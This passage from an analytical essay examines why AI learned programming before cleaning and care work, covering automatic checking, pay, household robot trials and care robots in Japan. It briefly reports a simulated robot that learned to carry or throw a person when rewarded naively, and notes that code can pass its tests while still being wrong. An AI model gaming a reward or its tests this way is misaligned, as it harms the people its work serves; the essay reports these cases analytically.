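### Why programming came before other office work

Erdil points out that these skills are recent in evolution. That may well explain why machines learned to program before they learned to clean, but it can't explain why programming came before most other office work. Preparing slides and auditing accounts are just as recent, and many office jobs have high exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job AI could do.

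In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early years, about this puzzle. Patel had expected a general technology to take over small tasks from all kinds of office workers, including consultants and accountants. Instead, programmers were by far the most affected, and coding dominated the revenue that AI companies earned from businesses building on their models.

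Karpathy answered that code is text, and language models learn from the internet's enormous supply of text. Programmers had also spent decades building tools that an AI agent can use straight away. For example, when an agent changes a program, existing software shows which lines are different. Slides have a visual layout, and nobody had built an equivalent tool to show changes in them.

Patel doubted that this was enough. He had tried to get models to rewrite transcripts and choose clips from them, which involves only text, and had been disappointed. His friend Andy Matuschak had given models examples of good flashcards to imitate, and had even trained them further on the task, but their cards didn't satisfy him. Karpathy accepted the point. He suggested that code is more structured than other text, but said he didn't have a very good answer.

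Neither Patel nor Matuschak mentioned automatic checking at this point, though it fits Patel's examples well. A programmer can write tests that show within seconds whether code works, but no program can reliably check whether a flashcard is good, so Matuschak had to judge the cards himself.

### How automatic checking helps

Suppose that a model solves a hard problem on 1 percent of its attempts and that the attempts are independent. If it tries 500 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

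1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If about five of a model's 500 answers are correct, developers with a perfect checker can keep a correct one and discard the rest. Without a checker, picking an answer at random works about 1 percent of the time.

Checking also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program marks each attempt, and the training process makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success. People can do the marking instead, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree about what is good.

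An automatic checker can't help a model learn if the model never succeeds. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI while working on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned by trial and error but hardly ever got a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance of a success in 500 attempts is only 0.05 percent. Developers now start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text, which raises the success rate enough for checking to be useful. Plentiful text and automatic checks are therefore best understood as two parts of the same explanation for why machines learned mathematics and programming early.

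Automatic checks also catch only the faults they test for. A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to maintain, just as some of OpenAI's Lean code is valid but proves the wrong theorem. This would help explain why models are much better at writing code than at producing finished software.

### Whether high pay comes first

Machines may instead have become good at programming because programmers are expensive. American employers pay software developers about $250 billion a year. A product that did a tenth of that work would be worth up to $25 billion a year to those employers, which gives AI companies a strong reason to buy training data, hire expert programmers and build automatic tests. Sales then pay for further improvements.

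Some people in the industry recommend focusing on lucrative work. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields where the return on using the best models is high. They built their benchmark around such fields, including finance, law and chip design, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Developers often try to raise their scores on prominent benchmarks, so the choice of benchmark can influence what models learn. Pay also affects where companies use the models they already have. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

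If investment matters most, programming became easier for machines partly because it was well paid, and cleaning may look hard partly because companies have spent much less on automating it. This reverses the usual explanation of the mismatch between wages and machine difficulty, in which programming happens to be easy for machines and is well paid because few people can do it.

Mathematics is a problem for this view. The wage bill for mathematicians outside teaching is about a thousandth of that for software developers, but AI's results in mathematics are at least as impressive. AI companies may have invested in mathematics for other reasons, such as prestige or the hope that better reasoning would carry over to programming. In that case, they still chose a skill that was easy to train, so checking remains part of the explanation. Accounting is a problem for the opposite reason. Its wage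 bill is more than half that of software development, but Patel saw no comparable boost to accountants' productivity in 2025.

### Cases that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about work that has only some of programming's advantages. The four kinds of work below all use skills that are recent in evolutionary terms, so the age of the skills gives no reason to expect different results.

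| Work | Automatic check | What Americans earn from it | AI's record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Partial, through tests | $250 billion a year | Writes most new code at Anthropic, but releases lag behind |
| Proving theorems | Very strong, once the proof is in Lean | Under $0.3 billion a year, outside teaching | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Playing *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game | Complete, since a run ends in a win or a loss | Very little | Wins over 90% of runs at base difficulty |
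| Research and design at Epoch AI | Little for the open-ended parts | Professional salaries | Below the standard for employees |

AI's record matches the checking column more closely than the pay column. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning nearly every time, though hardly anyone earns a living from playing it. Still, winning a game at its easiest setting is a much lower standard than satisfying an employer. Companies also developed these models with well-paid work in mind, so the prospect of money may have indirectly helped them win.

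Low-paid work on a computer would better test whether high pay is essential for AI to learn a job early. Karpathy suggested watching call centres, where the pay is below the US median. Employees there handle short, similar conversations and change some entries in a database. He expected AI to take about 80 percent of the volume at first and pass the rest to people, and he thought some companies would cut too many staff and have to rehire. If AI comes to handle calls as well as it writes code, high hourly pay can't be essential. But call centres employ so many people that their total wage bill could still attract investors. A small, badly paid occupation whose results a computer can check, such as copying a particular kind of record into a database, would better separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of money.

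Well-paid work that nobody can check automatically would also help test how much checking matters. Erdil's example is senior management, which is recent in evolutionary terms and which people do with very uneven success. He expected a severe shortage of training data and thought that AI would make managers more productive rather than replace them. If models became excellent at management as quickly as they did at programming, checking would look much less important. That would be hard to know, though, because without a quick test of good management, it is difficult to train models for the work or measure how well they do it.

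Freelance work offers some evidence that models can improve without an automatic checker. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work on real projects, such as architectural designs and video animations, with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began and on 15.8 percent in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is fast progress from a low base, but much slower than the rise on FrontierMath. Many of the projects are visual, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the lack of an automatic checker and how much from the models' trouble with images.

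High pay has not made models good at all valuable work, either. The best model scored only 12 percent on the GDPx benchmark when Kan and colleagues released it in November 2026. But they designed the tasks to be very hard, so the score is weak evidence about everyday work in finance or law.

The most direct evidence would be how much AI companies spent on training data, tests and tools for each occupation, and whether they spent it before or after models improved. If spending rose first in well-paid occupations and the models improved afterwards, that would support the idea that pay helps to create machine ability. If companies began spending heavily on programming only after models had shown promise at it, the ability led to the spending.

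## House cleaning: low-paid work that robots still do unreliably

Plentiful examples and quick automatic checks helped machines learn to program, but making a bed has neither. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that people don't post detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan. The company, which builds AI models for robots, sees Moravec's paradox largely as a shortage of data. Practice is also slow, because a robot that has made a bed can't try again until somebody messes it up.

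### Making a bed in an unfamiliar room

To make a slept-in bed, a robot first has to find the pillows and the edges of the duvet, which may be on the floor or under one another. It then has to stand within reach of one corner of the duvet, grip it and pull it towards the head of the bed. Next it has to walk round to the other side, often through a narrow gap, and do the same there. Finally, it has to put the pillows in place, smooth the duvet and check for anything it has missed.

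Finding things is partly the same visual problem that AI models make mistakes on in image tests. A robot can move to get a better view, and it has to move to see anything hidden behind the bed.

Soft materials are harder for a robot to handle than rigid objects. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, three for each. A duvet can fold anywhere, so describing its shape takes many more. Even a 20-by-20 grid of points on its surface would require 1,200 numbers to record their positions. Many of those points would be hidden inside folds, and a single pull could move them all.

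Gripping the duvet also takes a sense of force. As the robot's fingers close, they block its head cameras' view of the fabric, so it can't see whether it has caught one layer or two, a difference a person can feel. The fabric slips out if the grip is too weak, and pulling too hard may drag the whole duvet off the bed.

Robots need less precision to cross a room than to handle the objects in it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI review of what robots can do, Rivière and Denain (2026) observe that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Robots already deliver food in several cities, but most robots that handle household objects are still used only in labs.

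### How small errors add up

A chore consists of many steps, and one bad step can spoil it. Figure AI's dishwasher video of January 2026 showed 61 actions in a row. Suppose that a robot gets each of 60 steps right 99 percent of the time and that its errors are independent. Its chance of finishing the chore without an error is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%.

To finish nine times out of ten, a robot would have to get each step right 99.8 percent of the time, making no more than about one error in 570 steps.

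By the same calculation, a robot that got each step right only 95 percent of the time would complete all 60 steps about once in 22 attempts, so a film crew could probably record a flawless video of an unreliable robot in a day. Figure gave no error rates for the dishwasher task and did not say how many attempts the footage took, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out.

But not every error is fatal. A cleaner who drops a pillow picks it up again. If the robot that is right 99 percent of the time also notices and corrects four out of five of its errors, only 0.2 percent of its steps end in failure, and its chance of finishing rises to

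0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 89%.

Learning to recover from a slip can therefore be as useful as learning not to slip. It doesn't help with a broken glass, though.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure published a much more informative test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in which it had collected no training data, and had its humanoid robot, Figure 03, attempt three chores. An AI model called Helix 2.5 controlled the robot without a human operator. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's results, gives the number of successful trials for Helix 2.5 and for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human activity.

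| Chore | What counted as success | Helix 2.5 | Without the human recordings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Putting away toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
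| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's own text gives the last percentage as 9, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3 percent.

A trial earned no partial credit, and it counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy, each pillow and each side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding beforehand, and Figure checked that none of the test objects had appeared in the examples the robot learned the chores from.

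The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using examples from other places. The company also chose the chores, and its definition of a made bed did not include changing the sheets, which is a large part of the job in a hotel.

Toys may have the lowest success rate in the table because there were so many of them. If errors were independent, a 40 percent success rate over 14 toys would mean about 94 percent for each toy, since 0.94¹⁴ is roughly 0.4. The same reasoning gives about 89 percent for each towel, so the robot was probably better at handling a toy than a towel, as one would expect if soft materials are harder to handle. The estimate is rough because one awkward room could cause several failures at once.

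The robot's ability to recover from mistakes contributed to the results. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the test, describes how the robot sometimes responded to a failed grasp or fold by stepping back, changing its stance or walking around the bed to try again. The report adds that Figure does not consider the general-purpose humanoid a solved problem.

The two versions of the model had the same design and the same training on the chores, and they faced the same conditions, so the human recordings explain the rise from 8 to 56 percent. Figure calls this collection of recordings Index. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, adding about 35 minutes of activity every second. At that rate, Index gains more hours of activity in four days than a 30-year-old has spent awake.

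Index seems to be speeding up automation, as Erdil expected very large amounts of data to do. Yet an adult with only one lifetime of experience can make a stranger's bed almost every time. The remaining gap between robots and people may come from the better algorithms that Erdil attributes to the brain, or from recordings of other people being a poor substitute for pulling on a duvet oneself.

Other tests give very different success rates. In April 2026, Ticong reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that Stanford's AI Index had found robots failing roughly 88 percent of household tasks. Five months later, Figure's robot failed 44 percent of its trials. Success rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose and what they count as success, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress.

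### A wider range of chores

Physical Intelligence tested its robots on Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games, a set of 15 household challenges for humanoids at bronze, silver and gold level. The robots completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American. Under software control, they washed a greasy pan, opened a lock with a key, spread peanut butter and turned a sock inside out. For most tasks, the company gave its general robot model less than nine hours of additional examples.

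According to the company's own results, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average and got 72 percent of the way through a task. The success rate matters more to a household, since someone still has to finish any chore the robot leaves incomplete. A model without the general training on robot data never succeeded and got only 9 percent of the way. This result agrees with Figure's finding that broad experience helps a robot learn a particular chore.

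These results are weak evidence of how the robots would do in another home. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He said each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

Rivière and Denain also found that this was the main obstacle. In February 2026, seven months before the Helix 2.5 test, they rated robots on six household tasks using a five-level scale from early research to full commercial use. No task was rated above the middle level, "validated in lab". Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom, which included making the bed, reached that level because Physical Intelligence's robots had done both in homes they had not trained in, though often not on the first try.

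Cleaning a kitchen was one level lower. Figure's robot could load and start a dishwasher, but had shown this only with larger items, not forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots could wipe counters and put things away. No robot had done the whole job, and nobody had tested robots on dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher. Taking out the trash was at the same level, because no robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or tied it shut. Cooking simple meals was at the lowest level.

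The same skill can be much easier for a machine outside the home. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed a quality check. In another run, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and succeeded 99.4 percent of the time. The towels and napkins were uniform, and the robot stayed in one place. Helix 2.5, which had to fold unfamiliar towels in unfamiliar homes, finished the set of four only 62 percent of the time. Folding towels is low-paid work in either place, so pay doesn't explain the difference.

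Speed matters less in homes than in factories. Robots take two to ten times as long as people to do most household tasks, but the owner can go out while they work. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which created the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he predicted that today's humanoid robots would not become dexterous, however much investors spent on training them. He expects there to be plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people.

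His argument is based on touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). A video of someone making a bed shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or when the fabric began to slip. A robot that learns from such videos has to guess the forces, however many videos it learns from.

The Robot Olympics results are evidence against a strong version of this view. Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, and was surprised that Physical Intelligence's robots had none. Cameras near the robot's fingers record their rubber bending and the bread giving way under the knife, and the model estimates the force from those images. After seeing the results, Holson cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

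But a success rate of 52 percent could also mean that cameras alone let a robot do a job sometimes, though not reliably. A company could test this by running the same robot on the same chores with and without touch sensors.

Figure has already added touch sensors to its humanoid robots. The fingertips of Figure 03 can detect a force of three grams, slightly more than the weight of a penny, and each palm has a camera. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits this hardware with new dexterous skills, such as picking out single pills. If better touch sensors make humanoids dexterous, Brooks will have been right about the importance of touch but too pessimistic about how soon companies would provide it.

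Physical Intelligence disagrees with him. Its *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation, not dexterity. Generalisation means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. If so, more varied experience should help a good deal without new sensors, and Figure's rise from 8 to 56 percent suggests that it does.

The two views differ over what will happen as the data grows. If Brooks is right, success in unfamiliar homes should level off well below what a cleaner achieves. Figure reports that its model's error in predicting a robot's next action fell steadily with each doubling of the company's human recordings, over an eightfold range. That is encouraging for the company, but the error doesn't directly measure how well a robot makes beds.

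### What remote control shows about bodies and software

Tau Robotics, the San Francisco company that Frandino reported on in October 2026, usually sends two robots to a home, and a person at a central location operates each of them with some help from AI, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that the service began in summer 2026 as a pilot for up to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, using robots that cost $50,000 each to make. Since each robot still needs an operator, the price is weak evidence of what it would cost to replace the cleaner.

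Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes how a reporter from the magazine booked the service without at first saying they were a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The company blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. By November, Tau was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit.

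Tau's robots make beds and fold laundry by copying a human operator, whose motions are transmitted to them by sensors. Co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robots can already vacuum and mop by themselves. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, and it uses the data from each one to train software that should eventually need less human help.

The table compares these robots with others that have done household or similar work.

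| Robots | Who or what controlled them | Who reported the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 in 30 homes | Software | Figure | 56% of trials completed |
| Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics | Software | Physical Intelligence | 52% of attempts completed |
| Loki Robotics' cleaners on campuses and in offices | Software, with people taking over in unusual cases | Loki Robotics | Eight-hour shifts over six months |
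| 1X's Neo in a newspaper's trial | A person, for every chore | *Wall Street Journal* | Slow, with some falls |
| Tau's cleaners | A person, except for some vacuuming and mopping | MIT Technology Review | One failed visit and one fair one |

Remote control helps show whether a robot's body or its software limits it. If a person can clean a room through the robot, its body is good enough for that room, and it lacks software that can do what the person did. The reporter found Tau's robots slow but thorough and physically capable of cleaning, so control seems to be the main limit for much of the work.

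Failures of a remotely operated robot are harder to interpret because the operator sees less through its cameras than a person in the room would, may see it after a delay, and may feel nothing through its claws. If the robot leaves a tap dripping, the cause could be the claw, the camera view or the operator.

Some failures are clearly due to the robot's hardware. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so no software could have made that robot turn the shirt the right way out. The robot could peel an orange only after the company gave it a tool, which broke the rules of the challenge. But making a narrower gripper is a much smaller project than making a robot that can cope with any home.

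Remote control also offers evidence about whether robots need touch. Holson explains that robots of this kind learn from people who operate them through a task hundreds of times. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, so they can't send measured forces back to their operators. The operators evidently still manage to turn keys and spread peanut butter, so those tasks must be possible without touch. But the operators have spent their lives learning by touch how locks and peanut butter behave, and they use that knowledge when they look through a robot's cameras. Touch may therefore matter more for learning a skill than for using it. If so, Brooks could still be right about how robots need to learn.

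Figure could investigate the gap between 56 percent and 100 percent by having people operate its robots in the same 30 homes under the same rules. If the operators completed 95 percent of the trials, most of the gap would be due to software. If they completed only 60 percent, most of it would be due to the robot's body and the operator's equipment.

### Housework that nobody is paid for

Most cleaning in the United States earns no wage at all. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey, people aged 15 and over spend roughly half an hour a day on housework such as cleaning and laundry, averaged over the whole week and over those who do none. Cooking and washing up are extra. For about 270 million people, this comes to

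270 million × 0.5 hours × 365 days ≈ 49 billion hours a year.

If all 860,670 maids and housekeeping cleaners in the bureau's employer survey worked full-time, they would work about 1.8 billion hours a year. Unpaid housework takes about 27 times as long. The true ratio is lower because the survey misses many people who clean homes. Even if the paid total were three times as large, unpaid housework would still take about nine times as long.

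At the median cleaner's wage of $17.07 an hour, 49 billion hours would cost about $840 billion, more than three times what American employers pay software developers. Households would buy far less cleaning at that price, so the figure measures the work rather than a market. A wage-weighted measure counts each task by what people earn from it, so it gives this unpaid work no weight. Under that measure, a robot that could make every bed in the country would get credit only for the beds that employers pay someone to make.

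## Care work: low-paid work that depends on touch and trust

Home health and personal care aides do some housework but mostly work directly with a person, who may move suddenly, refuse help or get hurt. An aide might start the day by lifting a client out of bed, washing them, and giving them breakfast and their pills. The aide also keeps the client company, watches for changes in their health and writes up the visit. The aide earns the same hourly wage for all of these tasks, though some are much harder for machines than others.

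### Lifting a person

Between 2006 and 2015, Japanese humanoid robots such as RIBA moved people from beds to chairs, but a caregiver had to do part of the job, such as lifting the legs. In 2026, AIREC became the first humanoid to complete a transfer to a wheelchair without help. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's robot lifted a medical mannequin from a hospital bed, carried it to a wheelchair and put it down.

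The mannequin weighed 15 kg, about as much as a small child. AIREC also could not adjust when something went wrong. The researchers had trained a control program in simulation, and the real robot replayed the simulated movements. The same replay sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

AIREC is too weak to lift most adults. Miller and colleagues calculate the turning force needed at the shoulder to hold a 50 kg person, plus the robot's own 25 kg arm, half a metre away:

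(50 + 25) kg × 10 m/s² × 0.5 m = 375 newton metres.

AIREC's shoulder motors are rated at 220. The calculation seems to assume that one arm carries the whole person, but each shoulder would still need about 250 if two arms shared the weight equally.

In August 2026, a two-armed robot lifted an adult man from a mock care bed and moved him to a chair during a contest at a Beijing retirement community. It can carry up to 90 kg but is still a prototype, according to 北京日报's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026). A man taking part in a demonstration can keep still, but a client who is confused or in pain may not.

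In the simulations, Miller and colleagues also trained a robot for comparison, rewarding it mainly for bringing its hands to the person and the person to the wheelchair. On the longer of two routes, only one of five training runs produced a robot that could do the job. Of the other four robots, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, and two threw the person into the air. The researchers solved this by rewarding progress only while the robot's arms stayed close to the person, and by suggesting a rough path. When they also pushed the simulated person at random, to imitate spasms, the robot learned to hold the person more tightly.

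### The rest of the visit

Machines can do parts of washing and feeding. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which feeding robots let patients eat more independently and automated bathing systems took over some of the caregiver's work. These machines are still rare. Only 2.9 percent of the Japanese nursing homes in the paper's own study had a bathing robot in 2017. A person usually still has to undress the client and help them into the bath.

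A simple dispenser can do part of the job of giving medicine by releasing the right pills at the right time, but it can't make sure that the client swallows them or detect that they have made the client dizzy.

Sensors are good at detecting particular events, such as a fall or somebody getting out of bed. *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Japanese residential care facilities use a bed sensor every day. But an aide may also notice a change that nobody had decided to monitor, such as a client no longer finishing lunch, and ask why.

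Conversation and paperwork are the easiest parts of care work for current AI. Language models can talk fluently and turn an aide's spoken account into a written note, although the aide should check it. Some companies put conversational software in robots, such as the social robots for older Germans in Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). According to Eggleston and colleagues, there is suggestive evidence that robots improve mood and reduce loneliness.

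In care work, machines are better at talking and writing than at lifting and washing, which is roughly the order of difficulty Moravec would have predicted. No robot can yet do all the tasks in a client's home. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one American household that a robot has helped, but calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream".

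### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on robots in everyday care comes from Japan, where the government subsidises them. The government defines a robot as a device that senses information, makes a decision and acts on it, and counts monitoring systems as well as machines that move people.

Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes in 2017, 26 percent of which had at least one robot. Comparing these homes with the others could be misleading, because homes that struggle to hire staff may be the most eager to buy robots. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots each prefecture, or regional government, planned to subsidise. Homes in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots were more likely to have one. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, any extra staff in homes in those prefectures must be due to the robots.

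By this estimate, having robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent. The whole increase was in temporary or part-time staff. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to see staff retention as a problem, although the fall in turnover was not statistically significant.

The staffing estimates look too large to take literally. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase would mean about 12 more. A home probably could not have paid for that many, since the subsidies were typically at most ¥100,000 (about $1,000) per robot, most homes were nearly full, and robots had no significant effect on revenue growth. Some homes may instead have replaced full-time staff with a larger number of part-timers. Eggleston and colleagues have no data on hours and accept that the total amount of work may not have changed.

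*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a later study by three of the same researchers, used surveys from 2020 and 2022 and found much smaller differences. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3 percent more caregiving staff, or 1.2 extra people. As homes adopted more robots, fewer employees left, residents were restrained less often and there were fewer cases of bed sores, but robots that helped residents move around were associated with more falls.

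These are correlations, and well-managed homes might both buy robots and give better care. The 2017 data support that explanation, since homes with a human resources manager were more likely to have robots.

Neither study tests whether a machine could replace an aide, because most of these robots watched residents or helped a worker lift them. But the pattern of adoption does not fit Eggleston and colleagues' prediction that physically demanding tasks, such as lifting, would be among the first that homes automated. In 2017, monitoring robots were about twice as common as transfer aids, which help staff move people. By 2026, only 9.1 percent of residential facilities used a transfer aid daily, about a seventh of the share using bed sensors, even though transfer aids attract better subsidies.

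Lack of demand is unlikely to be the reason. Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), and caregivers most want robots to help with mobility, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). More capable machines are only now reaching care homes. The start-up donut robotics has been testing humanoids with a Japanese care-home operator since July 2026, according to the press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026).

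### Why care is hard to automate

When people call care work hard to automate, they may mean that a body is difficult to handle, that mistakes are dangerous, or that clients want a person to look after them. The table gives rough judgements of how much each obstacle matters for an aide's tasks.

| Task | Difficulty of physical handling | Harm a mistake could do | Wish for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
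| Lifting | High | High | Fairly weak |
| Washing | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Feeding | Moderate | High, from choking | Strong |
| Giving medicine | Low | High | Weak |
| Noticing a change in health | Low | High | Weak |
| Conversation | None | Usually low | Strong |
| Paperwork | None | Moderate | Very weak |

Like a duvet, a person's body is soft and hard to grip, but it also moves by itself and feels pain. AIREC's control program needs the exact positions of the person's shoulders, waist and thighs, which blankets or the robot's own arms can hide from a camera. Miller and colleagues consider touch sensing over the robot's whole body essential for future versions.

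Even a robot that handled people well most of the time might not be safe enough. A robot that lifted people 40 times a day with the 99.4 percent reliability of DYNA's napkin-folding robot would fail about once every four days. At 99.9 percent, it would still fail about 15 times a year. Not every failure would be a fall, and human carers also make mistakes, but a frail person may never recover from a broken hip. Miller and colleagues point out that a typical neural network comes with no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't cause a dangerous movement.

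The danger also slows learning. Figure could let its robots fail at making beds hundreds of times, but a robot can't be allowed to drop patients while it practises.

The preference for a human carer varies by task. In research that Eggleston and colleagues cite, nursing staff were fairly open to robots that help with heavy or indirect work, but worried more about robots taking over bathing, feeding and companionship. Relatives and other unpaid carers in Hungary had similar views. The people they look after may disagree. Henry Evans, who lost his speech and the use of his limbs after a stroke in 2002, has called robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. Some clients may also find it less embarrassing to be washed by a machine than by a stranger.

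### Whether a preference for people should count

Suppose a robot can wash a client as safely, gently and thoroughly as an aide, but the client still wants the aide. A measure of capability should still give the robot full credit for the washing. Otherwise, its score could change with public opinion even if the robot stayed the same.

It makes more sense to leave clients' preference for a human aide out of a capability score and include it in forecasts of how many aides people will employ. The case for counting it in the score is strongest for companionship. A lonely client may value a visit because another human being has come to see them, and a machine that talks equally well doesn't provide that part of the service. But no improvement in the machine could provide it, so a measure that counted it would make a perfect score impossible by definition.

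Some refusals are harder to classify. A client who fears that the robot will drop them is worried about its reliability, and may change their mind once it has a good safety record. A client with dementia may resist washing until someone calms them. Calming people is a skill, and a machine that lacks it will leave the client unwashed, so this refusal should count as a failure of the machine.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking clients again after several months of safe use. To test conversation, they could have consenting clients speak by telephone with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. If clients were equally satisfied with either until they learned which it was, their objection would be to talking with a machine rather than to how well it talks.

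### Why care pays so little

The large supply of possible aides may not fully explain their low pay, because they earn less than even other workers who need few qualifications. *The Pay Gap Between Care Workers and Workers at Comparable Jobs* (Dey, Loewenstein and Piccone, 2023) describes a method that economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics developed to compare aides with workers in jobs that require similar skills. The bureau found that care workers earn about 20 percent less than people in other jobs requiring little or no preparation (quoted in EconoFact's *Fact Check*, 2025).

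Researchers call such a gap a care penalty. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) looked for one among 10,670 young Americans between 1982 and 1993 by measuring how each person's pay changed when they entered or left care work. This method rules out lasting differences between people, such as ambition, as an explanation. The paper defined care work broadly, including teaching and medicine. After adjusting for experience, education and the demands of the job, it found that care work paid men 5 percent less and women 10 percent less. *Who Cares* (Hirsch and Manzella, 2014) reports that the penalties in the version published in 2002 were 6 percent for men and 5 percent for women.

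This is weak evidence about home aides. Child care had by far the largest pay penalty, while health workers other than doctors earned slightly more than expected, mainly because of nurses. The bureau's comparison is more relevant because it concerns aides specifically.

Hirsch and Manzella are more sceptical about the penalty. They rated every occupation by how much caring it involves and followed about 40,000 people who changed jobs. Moving to a job with substantially more caring (one standard deviation more) reduced pay by only 2 percent. They suggest that some people enjoy helping others enough to accept lower wages, so employers can fill the jobs without paying more.

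England and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since every occupation attracts people who like the work. They point out that those who most need care, such as children and sick people, are often least able to pay for it, so carers' wages depend on what relatives or taxpayers will spend. They also argue that people undervalue care because they associate it with what mothers do for free. A carer also can't easily look after more people per hour without giving each less attention.

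Scarcity still affects pay within care work. *Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers*, by Budig, Hodges and England, followed workers up to age 55 and found that care jobs with the strictest education and licensing requirements carried a wage bonus, while those that were easier to enter carried a wage penalty. But a shortage of workers doesn't always raise pay. In Japan, care employers have about twice as many job offers per applicant as employers in general, yet care workers earned an average of ¥965 an hour in 2017, only 7 percent above the average minimum wage. The government sets the prices nursing homes can charge, which limits what they can pay.

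Whichever explanation is right, a care penalty means that aides earn less than people with similar skills earn in other work. If the full 20 percent gap is a penalty, the median aide would earn about $21.50 an hour without it, instead of $17.21. Care would still be low-paid, since the US median is $24.51. But removing the penalty would raise aides' total wages from $155 billion to about $194 billion a year, an increase larger than the total American employers pay maids and housekeeping cleaners.

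## Driving and surgery: two jobs where pay and machine difficulty agree

Cleaners and care aides earn little for work that machines do badly, as Moravec's argument would lead one to expect. The paradox leaves out jobs like driving and surgery, where pay and machine difficulty agree. Taxi drivers also earn less than the US median, at $20.24 an hour, and they too depend on sight and movement, yet people in 15 American cities can now hail a driverless car. Surgeons earn $177.66 an hour, and no robot can yet take over an ordinary operation from them.

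### Robotaxis in 2026

Alphabet's Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). In September, its cars completed about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state regulator figures cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

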